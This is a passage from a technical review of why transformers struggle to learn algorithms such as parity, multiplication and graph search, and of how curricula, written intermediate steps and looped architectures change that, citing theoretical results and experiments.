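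The proof uses statistical queries, in which a learner can't look at individual examples but can ask for the average of any quantity over the data, up to some error. Gradient descent is similar because each update is based on an average over examples. For permutations of $N$ objects, Wang and colleagues proved that such a learner needs either $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or averages accurate to $N^{-\Omega(k)}$, where $\Omega(k)$ grows at least in proportion to $k$. However, with unlimited computing time, about $kN$ examples would be enough to identify the hidden permutations, ignoring logarithmic factors.

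A transformer can learn the algorithm if its training includes easier examples. In Wang and colleagues' curriculum, the first layer learns single hops, the second learns to combine them into double hops, and each later layer doubles the number of hops again. The number of examples required grows roughly as $k^4N^6$, which is large but not exponential.

Training on a mix of all difficulties from the start also works, because the layers still learn in order. An untrained layer attends equally to every position, so its output contains nothing useful, and the layers above it receive almost no gradient until that layer has learned its part of the algorithm.

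These proofs cover a simplified transformer without feed-forward sublayers and with some weights already set to match the solution. But a standard transformer behaved the same way. It learned to combine four hops from 100,000 examples with one, two or four hops, and failed when every example had four hops.

How much a curriculum helps may depend on the task. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions that require chaining several facts. A curriculum greatly reduced the data they needed, but they still needed more data for questions with more hops.

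### Solutions that are easy to lose

The parity of all the bits in a string is hard to learn for some reason other than its globality degree, which is constant because the number of 1s determines the parity. Altabaa and colleagues' models couldn't even fit their training data for this task.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that training misses the algorithm because of the shape of the loss around the right weights. They measure how strongly a function depends on its input by its average sensitivity, which is the number of bits for which flipping it alone would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 100 bits, the average sensitivity is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

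In a long text, a single bit has little influence on the output, but layer normalization can magnify the small difference the bit makes. Layer normalization divides each vector by the spread of its entries, so tiny differences become large when the spread is close to zero. A slight change to the weights can increase the spread, and then the signal disappears.

Hahn and Rofin proved that this problem is unavoidable for highly sensitive functions. Suppose a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, with $-1$ and $1$ as the two correct outputs. On long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to its weights causes an average squared error of about 1, the same as always outputting 0. The right weights therefore sit in a sharp minimum, a very narrow dip in the loss. The theorem predicts no such problem for majority and first-bit, whose sensitivity grows more slowly than the input length.

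They tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits, training each function ten times at each length. The minima for parity became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. Those for majority, first-bit and the average of the bits were far less sharp and changed little. In runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness shot up just as the loss fell to zero.

This also helps explain why models that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. A slightly inexact solution can give correct answers at the training length and still fail as the input grows.

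Sharpness less convincingly explains failures on short strings. Some of Hahn and Rofin's models learned parity on 25-bit strings, whereas Altabaa and colleagues' models failed on eight-bit strings, where the minimum should be much less sharp. The theorem also applies only in the limit of long inputs and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It describes the minimum but doesn't prove that training can't reach it.

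Later work has extended the argument, but also shows how hard it is to predict learning this way. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links functions that involve products of more bits to larger weights and more sharply curved minima. The proof about parity in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* relies on a property of transformers with random weights. On long enough inputs, such a transformer almost certainly has at least one input string for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The same proof applies to the first-bit function, but transformers learn that function reliably at moderate lengths.

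Training can fail even when the loss has no bad local minima to trap it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different kind of network, which combines its inputs in a binary tree. For parity, the loss of these networks has no such minima, but gradient descent still can't learn the class of parity functions in a polynomial number of steps.

A bias towards less sensitive functions can also make transformers more likely to learn heuristics. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found that a strong bias towards simple functions helps transformers learn parities of a few bits from noisy data. But when a shortcut is available, the same bias often keeps them from learning more complex features.

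### The middle digits of a product

A transformer trained on multiplication can learn part of the task and then stop improving. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers, even on its training data. A model with 12 layers did no better.

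Some digits of a product are much harder to compute than others. In $8331 \times 5015$, four products of single digits contribute directly to the thousands digit: $8 \times 5 + 3 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 + 1 \times 5 = 48$. Adding the 1 carried from the hundreds gives 49, so the digit is 9 and the 4 carries over. The carry from the hundreds depends on six more products, so the model needs ten products for the thousands digit but only one for the last digit.

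The model learned the first digit and the last two almost immediately, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the four digits between the first digit and the hundreds digit. The digits it learned quickly fit the regularities that Dziri and colleagues had identified.

The same small network can do the whole calculation. Bai and colleagues trained another copy with implicit chain of thought, a procedure that starts with training examples that include written working. After each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens of the working, until only the question and answer were left. This copy got every test problem right without writing any steps.

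In this model, first-layer attention heads each attended to one digit from each factor and stored information about their product at positions before the answer. When the model reached an output digit, the second layer retrieved the products needed for that digit. Probes could read the running total, such as the 49 in the example, much more accurately from this model than from the one with ordinary training.

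This suggested a more direct remedy. Bai and colleagues went back to training without written working, but also trained two attention heads to predict the running total at each digit. Accuracy rose to 99%.

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. The loss on the middle digits stopped falling, and accuracy stayed the same through 60 passes over the data. But a long plateau would look similar, and a larger model may get past it. They cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning.

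The plateau may also be another case of missing partial credit. A middle digit is the ones digit of a sum of products, so leaving out one product usually makes the digit wrong. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) supports this reading with a proof about the parity of $k$ bits, where $k$ grows in proportion to the input length. No iterative learning method can beat guessing with a polynomial number of examples and queries if it gets no feedback on intermediate results, but a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers can learn the task with a staged version of implicit chain of thought.

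Another response is to change how the problem is presented. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the relevant digits are far apart only because transformers read numbers as a single line of text. If the products of digits are laid out in a grid, a model that repeatedly applies a local rule needs only 321 parameters to multiply. However, the grid already pairs the digits, which Bai and colleagues' transformer had to learn to do.

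### Matching remedies to causes

Restricting the training data to problems within the model's capacity makes sense if harder problems strengthen a heuristic. It should not help with the cycle task, which has no degree heuristic to suppress and remains hard even for models with enough layers.

A curriculum addresses the lack of partial credit if solving the easy problems produces pieces that the model can reuse on the hard ones. This fits Xu and colleagues' results with training graphs of a single depth. A curriculum would probably do less for Ye and colleagues' random graphs, which already contain many nearby pairs. It also wouldn't make the solution to parity less sharp. It might help a model find that solution without helping it on longer strings.

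Auxiliary targets, such as the running totals in multiplication, also provide partial credit, so their success can't show whether the original problem was a local optimum or a missing signal. Using them also requires knowing useful intermediate results in advance. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) lists as an open question how much intermediate supervision a model needs and of what kind.

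If sharpness is the main obstacle, it should help to let the number of computation steps grow with the input, either by having the model write down intermediate results or by changing the architecture. This would fit the success of Liu and colleagues' LSTM on parity, since an LSTM updates its state at every token. Simply adding layers was not enough for Ye and colleagues' models to succeed on chains or for Bai and colleagues' models to succeed on multiplication.

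None of these accounts fully explains why Saparov and colleagues' models failed on larger graphs, because the training data already included easy problems and the models had more layers than they needed.

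## Do written intermediate steps make an algorithm easier to learn?

A transformer that writes intermediate steps can carry out longer serial computations, because it reads back each token it has written. Written steps can also make an algorithm much easier to learn, but mainly when the training data include the correct steps. A model that gets feedback only on its final answer has to find useful steps itself, which can be as hard as learning the task without written steps.

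### One gate per token

When a model writes a token, a result from its last layer becomes available to its first layer in the next forward pass. Li, Liu and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can therefore use up to 3,232 layers in sequence. But if its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits.

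In the cup game, the model can write the ball's position after each swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a few layers are enough for any number of swaps.

The same idea explains why $T$ written tokens can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. Take a circuit with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that computes $x_3 = \text{NOT } x_1$ and then $x_4 = x_2 \text{ AND } x_3$. The model writes the value of $x_3$, then $x_4$. In Li, Liu and colleagues' construction, each position's code stores the type of the next gate and the indices of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, which are already in the text, and the feed-forward sublayer applies the gate, so each step computes only one gate however deep the circuit is.

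This construction builds the whole circuit into the position codes, with a different circuit for each input length. It proves that suitable weights exist, but gives no reason to expect training to find them.

### How many steps a problem needs

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing $t$ tokens. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that proofs of this kind use the written tokens to keep track of the machine's state and the contents of its tape.

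To look up a symbol on the tape, the model has to match numbers that attention computed at different positions. Attention produces averages, so a count of $x$ at position $i$ appears as $x/i$, and equal counts at different positions have different values. Merrill and Sabharwal normalize the vector $(x/i,\ 1/i,\ -x/i,\ -1/i)$ to length one. This removes the common factor $1/i$, so two vectors match exactly when the counts are equal.

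In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate $t$ written steps on an input of length $n$ in time $t^2 + n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The following summary combines these results with the bound for very short chains.

| Steps written | What fixed-depth transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in TC0 | Majority |
| About $n$ | At least every regular language | Five cups and any number of swaps |
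| About $n^2$ | At least every problem a Turing machine solves in time $n^2$ | Finding whether a path follows one-way edges |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P | Solving a system of linear equations |

For the first row, Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only that chains of logarithmic length stay within L, and Abbe and colleagues tightened this bound to TC0. Feng and colleagues studied particular problems in 2023. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, they showed that written steps let transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that transformers probably can't answer directly. Li, Liu and colleagues note that the results of Feng and colleagues include a P-complete problem.

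Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision, attention only to strictly earlier positions and a slightly more flexible form of layer normalization. A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. With $n^2$ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a million forward passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that such long runs are probably impractical with a large model.

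In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved that transformers can solve strictly more problems with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ intermediate steps than with $r(n)$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any reasonable $r(n) \geq n$. For example, they can solve some problems with $n^{1.01}$ steps that they can't solve with $n$. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture, because it builds on the classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems with more time. So no single polynomial number of steps, such as $n^3$, is enough for every problem in P.

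### More computation or more feedback?

A training example with written steps contains more information than one with only the answer, so a model that does better with steps may have benefited from the extra feedback rather than the extra serial computation. Li, Liu and colleagues separated these effects with a "hint" condition, in which the model learns to predict the same intermediate results at positions along the input but cannot read them back.

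Researchers trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects, evaluate circuits and square a number repeatedly. For example, squaring 2 repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after division by 997 gives 4, 16, 256 and 731. On all three tasks, models did much better with written steps than with hints, which gave extra feedback without written steps. The difference was especially large when models had few layers. Without written steps, accuracy on the rearrangements was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing. Extra feedback alone was therefore not enough on these tasks.

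The pattern was different for addition modulo 7, which needs little serial depth. Shallow models with hints did well on sequences of moderate length, but written steps helped considerably on long ones. So written steps can make a task easier to learn even when a few layers are enough to represent the solution.

### Parity from running totals

Suppose each input has 64 bits, and the task is to say whether a particular 32 of them contain an odd number of 1s. The learner doesn't know which 32 bits matter, and there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possibilities. A guess based on only 31 of the right bits agrees with the answer exactly half the time, so the learner can't tell from its accuracy that it has made progress.

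Now suppose every training example also shows whether the running total is odd or even after each relevant bit. If the first four relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the totals are odd, odd, even and odd. Each total depends only on the previous total and one new bit. At each step, the learner has to choose that bit from 64 candidates, and each wrong candidate fits only about half the examples. The learner can test each candidate separately, and there are $32 \times 64 = 2{,}048$ candidates across the 32 steps.

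Abbe and colleagues used these running totals to lower the task's globality degree from the number of relevant bits to 2. Their transformers then learned parity easily.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that intermediate steps can make such a task learnable for a neural network, in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. Their proof is for a recurrent network and arranges the steps as a tree, starting with the parities of pairs of bits, then of groups of four, and so on. They also tested transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits in which the answer depended on half the bits. With 32 bits, the transformer learned the task easily when given intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

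*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained with teacher forcing, which means the model sees the correct earlier steps while it learns to predict the next one. When $d$ is large, a single gradient update on slightly more than $d^2$ examples of $d$ bits each is enough to learn the task.

At the start of training, the model attends equally to all earlier positions. If we write the bits as $1$ and $-1$, the correct result of a step is the product of its two inputs, so multiplying that result by both inputs always gives 1. With the bits at any other pair of positions, the product averages nearly zero over the data. The gradient is therefore larger for the two correct positions than for the others, and one large update moves nearly all the attention to them. This calculation relies on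 a simplified model whose attention depends only on position and whose feed-forward sublayer already turns the average of two bits into their parity.

Kim and Suzuki proved that without intermediate steps, any method that relies on slightly inaccurate average gradients needs far more updates. The answers alone contain enough information, since Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve systems of linear equations, can find the relevant bits from about as many examples as there are bits. But gradient-based training can't easily extract this information.

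Wies and colleagues extended their result from parity to every function in P. The training data include the value of every gate in a circuit for the function, so the network has to learn only simple operations on a few earlier values. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned in polynomial time from answers alone. But writing out the steps requires already knowing the circuit. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate results could give a similar advantage.

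### What a visible chain saves

Learning theorists have asked how the number of training examples needed grows with the length $T$ of the chain. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that applies the same next-token rule $T$ times. One learner sees only prompts and answers, while another also sees the whole chain. Both must predict only the final answer on new prompts.

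The result depends on the VC dimension of the set of possible rules. This is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of yes-or-no outputs. When this dimension is finite, the number of examples needed grows at most linearly with $T$ when learning from answers alone, and at most with $\log T$ when the chain is visible. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that with a visible chain, the number of examples needn't grow with $T$ at all. From answers alone, almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur, depending on the set of rules.

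A visible chain helps because it shows every application of the same rule. A chain of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 applications, whereas an answer shows only the last one. But if every step had its own rule, the number of examples would have to grow with $T$ even with a visible chain.

In practice, written intermediate steps may help more by reducing the computation needed for learning than by reducing the number of examples. A model with finitely many weights of finite precision can represent only finitely many rules. Joshi and colleagues proved that this puts an upper limit on the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone, however long the chain of steps. But finding a rule that fits those examples can still be computationally intractable.

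They show this for a simple rule, which takes a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold. When the chain is visible, linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. If threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from answers alone to predict much better than guessing. This assumption follows from common assumptions in cryptography, such as that RSA encryption is hard to invert.

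These theorems describe the best possible learner, which may do better than gradient descent on a transformer. They also assume that test prompts resemble the training prompts and need chains of the same length.

### Steps that work on longer problems

A model trained on correct intermediate steps may still learn to use them only for chains of the lengths it saw in training. Abbe and colleagues found this on the cycle task, where a model must decide whether two nodes lie on the same cycle. Transformers easily learned problem sizes they had failed to learn from answers alone when the training examples also listed the nodes along the path. But a model trained on 24-node graphs with the two nodes six steps apart failed when they were twelve steps apart. The test graphs were no larger than the training graphs, so only the longer chain made the task harder.

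Their remedy, the inductive scratchpad, has the model compute each new state as if the text contained only the question and the previous state. Attention masks hide older states, and the position numbers restart after each state. In the cycle task, the state is just the current node, so the twelfth step looks the same as the second. With this change, the model generalized from six steps to twelve.

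The method also worked on arithmetic. Models trained on parity with up to 30 bits generalized to 50 or 55, depending on the run. For addition, models generalized from 10 digits to 18 with one input format, and from 4 digits to 26 with a less natural one. In all these tasks, the researchers chose a short state by hand. To search a branching graph, the state would have to include the visited nodes as well as the current one, so it would grow with the search.

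### Learning depth-first search from traces

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, from November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi analyse a full depth-first search on graphs with branches, cycles and dead ends. The model reads a list of one-way edges and writes one node per move, including the moves back from dead ends. They give computer-checked proofs of all their theoretical results.

A one-layer transformer cannot search a graph efficiently. Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's size as the number of heads times the vector length times the bits per number, which is the amount of information that attention can deliver to one position. On graphs with $N$ nodes and many edges, this size must grow at least in proportion to $N^2$ for one layer to find even the only edge that leaves a given node.

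This is difficult because the two ends of an edge are separate tokens. At the token for the end of an edge, a single layer has no information about where the edge starts, so it can't pick out the right edge and has to pass on a summary of all of them. The proof turns this into a communication problem in which one person encodes a list of bits in the ends of the edges and another chooses which edge to ask about. A short summary written before the choice cannot contain every bit. The result is about the layer's width and implies no difference in running time or number of parameters.

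With two layers, a size of about $N \log N$ is enough for the whole search. The first layer copies each token to the next position, so the token at the end of an edge also carries its start. The second layer then uses two heads:

- The forward head gives a high score to every node that the current node leads to, and cancels the score of any node already in the trace.
- The backtracking head gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current one.

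Suppose the search has moved from A to B, and B leads to C and D. If the trace already contains C, the forward head selects D. Once D is also found to be a dead end, only A still has a high enough score, so the search returns to A.

Additional layers let the model look ahead before each move. For $k \geq 3$, Ma and Sojoudi construct a $k$-layer transformer that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. If an unvisited neighbour leads to the goal within this distance, the model moves to that neighbour. Otherwise, it continues the ordinary search. The construction lets positions attend to later ones, which most language models don't allow. Looking ahead doesn't guarantee the shortest path, and it doesn't always make the search much shorter.

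They also proved that a two-layer model can learn the search from written traces, under strong assumptions. Training changes only where the second layer's two heads attend, while the first layer and the parts of the second layer that determine what those heads write stay fixed. The training graphs all have the same shape, with one node that leads to several dead ends, and every renaming of the nodes is equally common in the curriculum. The initial weights also need a particular pattern. If they are all equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

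Under these conditions, training with very small parameter updates drives the error towards zero on every directed graph with $N$ nodes. The model learns to search all of these graphs from examples of only one shape, because the symmetry leaves little to learn except whether two node names match.

Ma and Sojoudi tested the theory on 64,325 search states from 300 random 16-node graphs. The model soon chose valid moves in nearly all of them. The exceptions were states in which the current node had an edge back to the node the search had come from, which took about 500 times as much training.

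The theorem does not cover graphs larger than those in training, because the size of the weight matrices depends on $N$. The fixed parts also perform much of the computation, such as matching each edge's start to its end. Saparov and colleagues' models had to learn everything from search traces and had trouble naming an unvisited neighbour in large graphs. Ma and Sojoudi's construction shows that two layers are enough for this step, so those failures probably came from training.

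### Steps that the model has to find

Reinforcement learning is a different learning problem because the model isn't given correct steps to learn from. It writes its own steps and receives a reward, often only for a correct final answer.

Kim and Suzuki studied an intermediate case in which the model generates its own chain but still gets feedback on every step. They trained one-layer models on 100,000 64-bit examples. With 32 relevant bits, the model's steps improved, but its final answers never beat guessing and training eventually became unstable. Mistakes in early steps had corrupted the inputs to later ones. The model could learn the same task with teacher forcing, or without it when a filter blocked each level of the tree until the level below had become informative. With the filter, the model learned the levels one after another.

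Removing the feedback on steps makes learning harder still. Abbe and colleagues proved that, without this feedback, a randomly initialized transformer cannot learn to tell one large cycle from three smaller ones, even if it can write a scratchpad of polynomial length. In their proof, training minimizes the average error over all the scratchpads the model might write, which is close to maximizing the expected reward for a correct answer. They conjecture that unsupervised scratchpads never overcome a high globality degree.

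Joshi and colleagues' hardness result leads to a similar conclusion. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, reinforcement learning uses the same information as learning from prompts and answers alone. Under their assumption, no method limited to this information can learn every iterated threshold rule from scratch in polynomial time.

Pretraining, however, exposes language models to many worked solutions, so some of their attempts may already be correct before reinforcement learning begins. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it completes the whole chain about once in a million attempts. With a 90% chance per step, it succeeds in 12% of attempts, so reinforcement learning has many correct attempts to reward. The reward is a weaker signal when the answer is yes or no, because a wrong chain often reaches the right answer by luck.

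Easier problems can also provide early rewards. The proof that transformers can learn depth-first search by reinforcement learning relies on a curriculum that starts with easier problems. Among large models, Rameshkumar and colleagues found that reasoning models search further than others, but this result can't show whether the models discovered new steps during reinforcement learning or became more reliable at steps they had already learned from text.

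### When the next step is still hard

Writing out steps creates more opportunities for error. Wies and colleagues proved that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured when all earlier steps are correct. Teacher forcing gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so longer chains need more accurate steps.

For some problems, the chain would have to be impractically long. Transformers that write polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, so if P differs from NP, no polynomial number of steps is enough to solve satisfiability for all inputs.

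A short chain can also leave the hardest part of the problem in a single step. On a path-star graph, the model must search to the end of an arm before it writes the first node after the centre, and the written path does not include that search.

A depth-first trace avoids this problem because any unvisited neighbour is a valid next move. The model only has to look up the edges from the current node and check which nodes it has visited. But the trace also includes dead ends, and can contain almost two moves for every node the search reaches. Each decision is easier, but on a large graph the model has many more chances to miss an edge.

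## Do looped transformers learn a procedure that can be run for longer?

Small looped transformers can learn a step that still works when they repeat it more times than they did in training. Models trained on chains of up to 12 facts have followed chains of 19, and models trained on strings of fewer than 20 bits have computed the parity of more than 40. But too many loops can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and accuracy falls on problems much longer than those in training.

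### One block, many passes

A looped transformer computes $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, e)$, where $h_t$ holds the vectors at all positions after $t$ loops, $e$ is the embedded input, and $F$ uses the same weights in every loop. Like chain of thought, looping adds serial steps, but it passes whole vectors from one step to the next instead of single tokens. The user can also change the number of loops after training.

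Looped transformers date from 2018, when Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which uses the same weights at every layer and has a mechanism that determines when to stop. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues showed how to set the weights of a shallow looped transformer by hand so that it works as a programmable computer.

At a given depth, looping adds essentially nothing to what a transformer can represent, because an ordinary transformer could have the same weights in every block. If looping helps at equal depth, it must be because it makes good solutions easier to learn.

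One possible reason is that an ordinary transformer stores each fact in particular layers. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it retrieves John Lennon in its early layers and then has to retrieve his spouse. If only the early layers store that second fact, the later layers can't retrieve it. A looped model runs its early layers again, so it can retrieve the fact on the next loop.

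*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. In training, 5% of the facts appeared on their own but never in a two-step question. On two-step questions built from these facts, ordinary transformers with four and eight layers failed completely, while a four-layer block run twice learned to answer them. In the eight-layer model, the result of the first step became readable only from about the seventh layer, too late to look up the second fact.

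Many looped models also add the original input again at every loop, which is called input injection or recall. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) explains why this can matter. A model that can safely run for any number of loops must settle at a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged. For example, if the state is a single number that starts at the input $x_0$, repeating the update $x \to x/2$ leads to 0 whatever $x_0$ is. Adding the input at every loop changes the update to $x \to x/2 + x_0$, which leads to $2x_0$ and so still depends on the input.

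Labovich proved that, for almost all weights, a loop that does not re-inject the input has only isolated fixed points, so the input can at most determine which of these preset states the model reaches. As the loop converges, the influence of small changes to the input shrinks exponentially, which makes it hard to learn even which state each input should lead to. Re-injection avoids both problems and works more reliably if the model also normalizes its vectors after each loop.

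In Labovich's experiments, single-layer looped models without re-injection scored 0% on running totals of 512 bits after training on 32 bits. They did better on chess and sudoku, where the input size stayed the same, but always scored far below the models with re-injection on harder problems.

However, a model that stops at the right time doesn't have to settle. Kohli and colleagues' models had no re-injection, and adding it did not stop their answers from getting worse after too many loops.

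### Longer problems with more loops

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained looped models on tasks with a known iterative solution. For parity, each loop can shift the string by one place and combine the bit that arrives at the answer position with the result so far, so a string of $n$ bits takes $n$ loops.

The training data included the number of loops for each problem but no intermediate results. The model received feedback after 11 loops on an 11-bit string and after 12 loops on a 12-bit string. The same block had to produce correct answers at every loop count, which favours a step that works anywhere in the sequence of loops.

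Fan and colleagues trained looped transformers on lengths below 20. The models were then nearly perfect on parity beyond 40 bits. They were also nearly perfect on addition and copying at ten places beyond the training lengths, where ordinary next-token transformers failed. Three other models generalized less well: an ordinary transformer 20 times as deep as the looped block, one with pause tokens, and one that always looped 20 times. The parity result fits Hahn and Rofin's account of why a fixed number of layers makes parity hard, but knowing how many steps a solution takes helps substantially.

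Kohli and colleagues trained a model without this help. It received an entity and a list of relations and had to name the entity at the end of the chain. The prompt did not contain the facts, so the model had to learn them in training. There were 200 entities and 10 relations, and each relation mapped the entities one-to-one, so the answer depended on every step. The number of loops was either fixed or drawn at random from 2 to 8 for each batch, regardless of the length of the chain. Training began with single facts and two-hop chains, and added longer chains whenever accuracy reached 95%.

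When all models were trained on chains of up to 12 hops, those trained with six loops reached 14 hops when given extra loops at test time, and those trained with eight reached 19. Models trained with random loop counts also reached 19. No model did well on longer chains without extra loops, and extra loops helped only models trained with more than four.

The model with random loop counts needed more than 1.3 million updates to learn four hops, but relatively few more to reach 19, which suggests that it had found a rule it could reuse. Success also depended on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues initialized the block so that it left its input unchanged. With the usual random initialization, four out of five runs of the same model could solve longer chains with extra loops, to varying degrees, and one could not.

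At every chain length, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, a decline called overthinking. The decline was slower in models trained with random loop counts. Longer chains had lower peaks, which left less room for decline.

A looped model therefore needs a good rule for when to stop. Fan and colleagues chose the loop at which the model was most confident. For addition and copying, where the output stayed stable for several loops, making this choice separately for each example worked almost as well as knowing the right number of loops. It worked less well for parity, where the output did not settle. Kohli and colleagues found that stopping when the prediction barely changed was often too early, so their rule also requires the model to be confident.

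### Looped and ordinary models of equal depth

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) compares looped and ordinary models on a task in which every intermediate step has a known answer. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node cycle in random order, and the model must name the node that is a specified number of hops, from 1 to 15, after a given start. No query requires more than eight steps, because the target can be reached from either direction. For example, 15 hops forward lead to the same node as one hop back.

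The main comparison was between a four-layer block run eight times and an ordinary 32-layer transformer. Both had the same training schedule and took about 329 minutes each to train on the same hardware. The looped model had 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one had 25.7 million. The table shows how many of five runs learned every distance.

| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Ordinary, 32 layers |
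|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary model can usually learn the task with smaller updates, as the second row shows, so the first row isn't evidence that it can't. It also succeeded in two of five runs at the highest learning rate when it received extra feedback at three intermediate layers. Looping's advantage here is that training works over a wider range of learning rates.

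Depth still mattered. At the highest learning rate, no model with eight or fewer total layers, counting repetitions, solved the task, and neither did a 16-layer block that ran only twice.

Probes showed that the looped and ordinary models reached the answer differently. In the looped model, the nodes along the path became readable one after another, at roughly one hop per loop. When an eight-layer block had only four loops for eight hops, it made several hops in a single loop. In an ordinary model that had learned the task, no node after the start was readable in the first 25 layers on a four-hop problem, and all four became readable between layers 26 and 30.

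To check that the looped model used these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced them partway through with states from a prompt that had the same cycle but a different start. The model then finished the other walk. In two of three runs it always gave the other prompt's answer if the swap came after the second loop, and in the third run if it came after the sixth. The evidence is weaker for states from a prompt with a different cycle, where the model continued correctly from the transplanted node along its own cycle in only one of five runs.

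Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found a similar pattern on a version of the cup game in which the model must give the combined arrangement after every update. With each loop, the correct answers extended a constant number of positions further from the start of the sequence. Training determined this number, which across 23 models was almost exactly proportional to the number of updates per training loop. Models trained with one loop per update advanced one position per loop, and those trained with one loop for every four updates advanced four.

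In theory, transformers can take a shortcut by merging neighbouring updates, and Li and colleagues found this shortcut in some ordinary language models. When Zhang and colleagues trained looped models with a number of loops that grew only logarithmically with sequence length, the models still went through the sequence from start to end. But Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction uses a block of eight layers, so it isn't clear that the two- and four-layer blocks in these experiments had enough layers for the shortcut.

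These models worked at a steady speed, so extra loops could complete unfinished problems even when the sequences stayed the same length. Training had used about eight loops for sequences of 32 rearrangements of four objects. On sequences of that length, average accuracy per position rose from 69% with 8 loops to 97% with 16, but fell to 78% with 48.

The difficulty of learning did not follow the complexity classes. Models learned to combine the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, although this problem is complete for NC1. They struggled with all 120 rearrangements unless Zhang and colleagues first taught them how to combine two. Even with 60, many runs that started from random weights failed, while all four that started from a model already trained with a different number of loops succeeded.

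### The window of useful loops

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact explanation of overthinking in one simplified model. The model is a single attention layer that runs in a loop and marks which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected.

The input for a graph of $N$ nodes is a matrix $P$. Row $i$ gives the probabilities for one step of a random walk from node $i$. The walk stays there with probability at least one half and otherwise moves to a neighbour. $P^m$ gives the probabilities for $m$ steps. A walk never leaves the connected component in which it starts, and after enough steps it is equally likely to be at any node there. The training target is this final distribution.

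With ideal weights, each loop cubes the matrix. Three loops give $P^{27}$ and six give $P^{729}$. This matches the tripling of reach per layer that Ye and colleagues found in a similar model. But training usually settles on slightly different weights. Under Yang and colleagues' assumptions, their whole effect reduces to a single ratio $\gamma$, and the state after $t$ loops is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,(P^{3^t} - E).$$

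Every entry of $E$ is $1/N$, so $E$ contains no information about the graph. The model computes exact powers of $P$ when $\gamma = 1$, but when $\gamma < 1$, each loop moves the result closer to $E$.

Training pushes $\gamma$ below one because the random walk hasn't fully spread out after the $K$ loops used in training. Giving the graph-dependent part less weight reduces the remaining error, but it also weakens the correct signal. If that weight is $q$ at the end of the training loops, the average loss is

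$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\kappa(1-q)^2 + \delta q^2\right].$$

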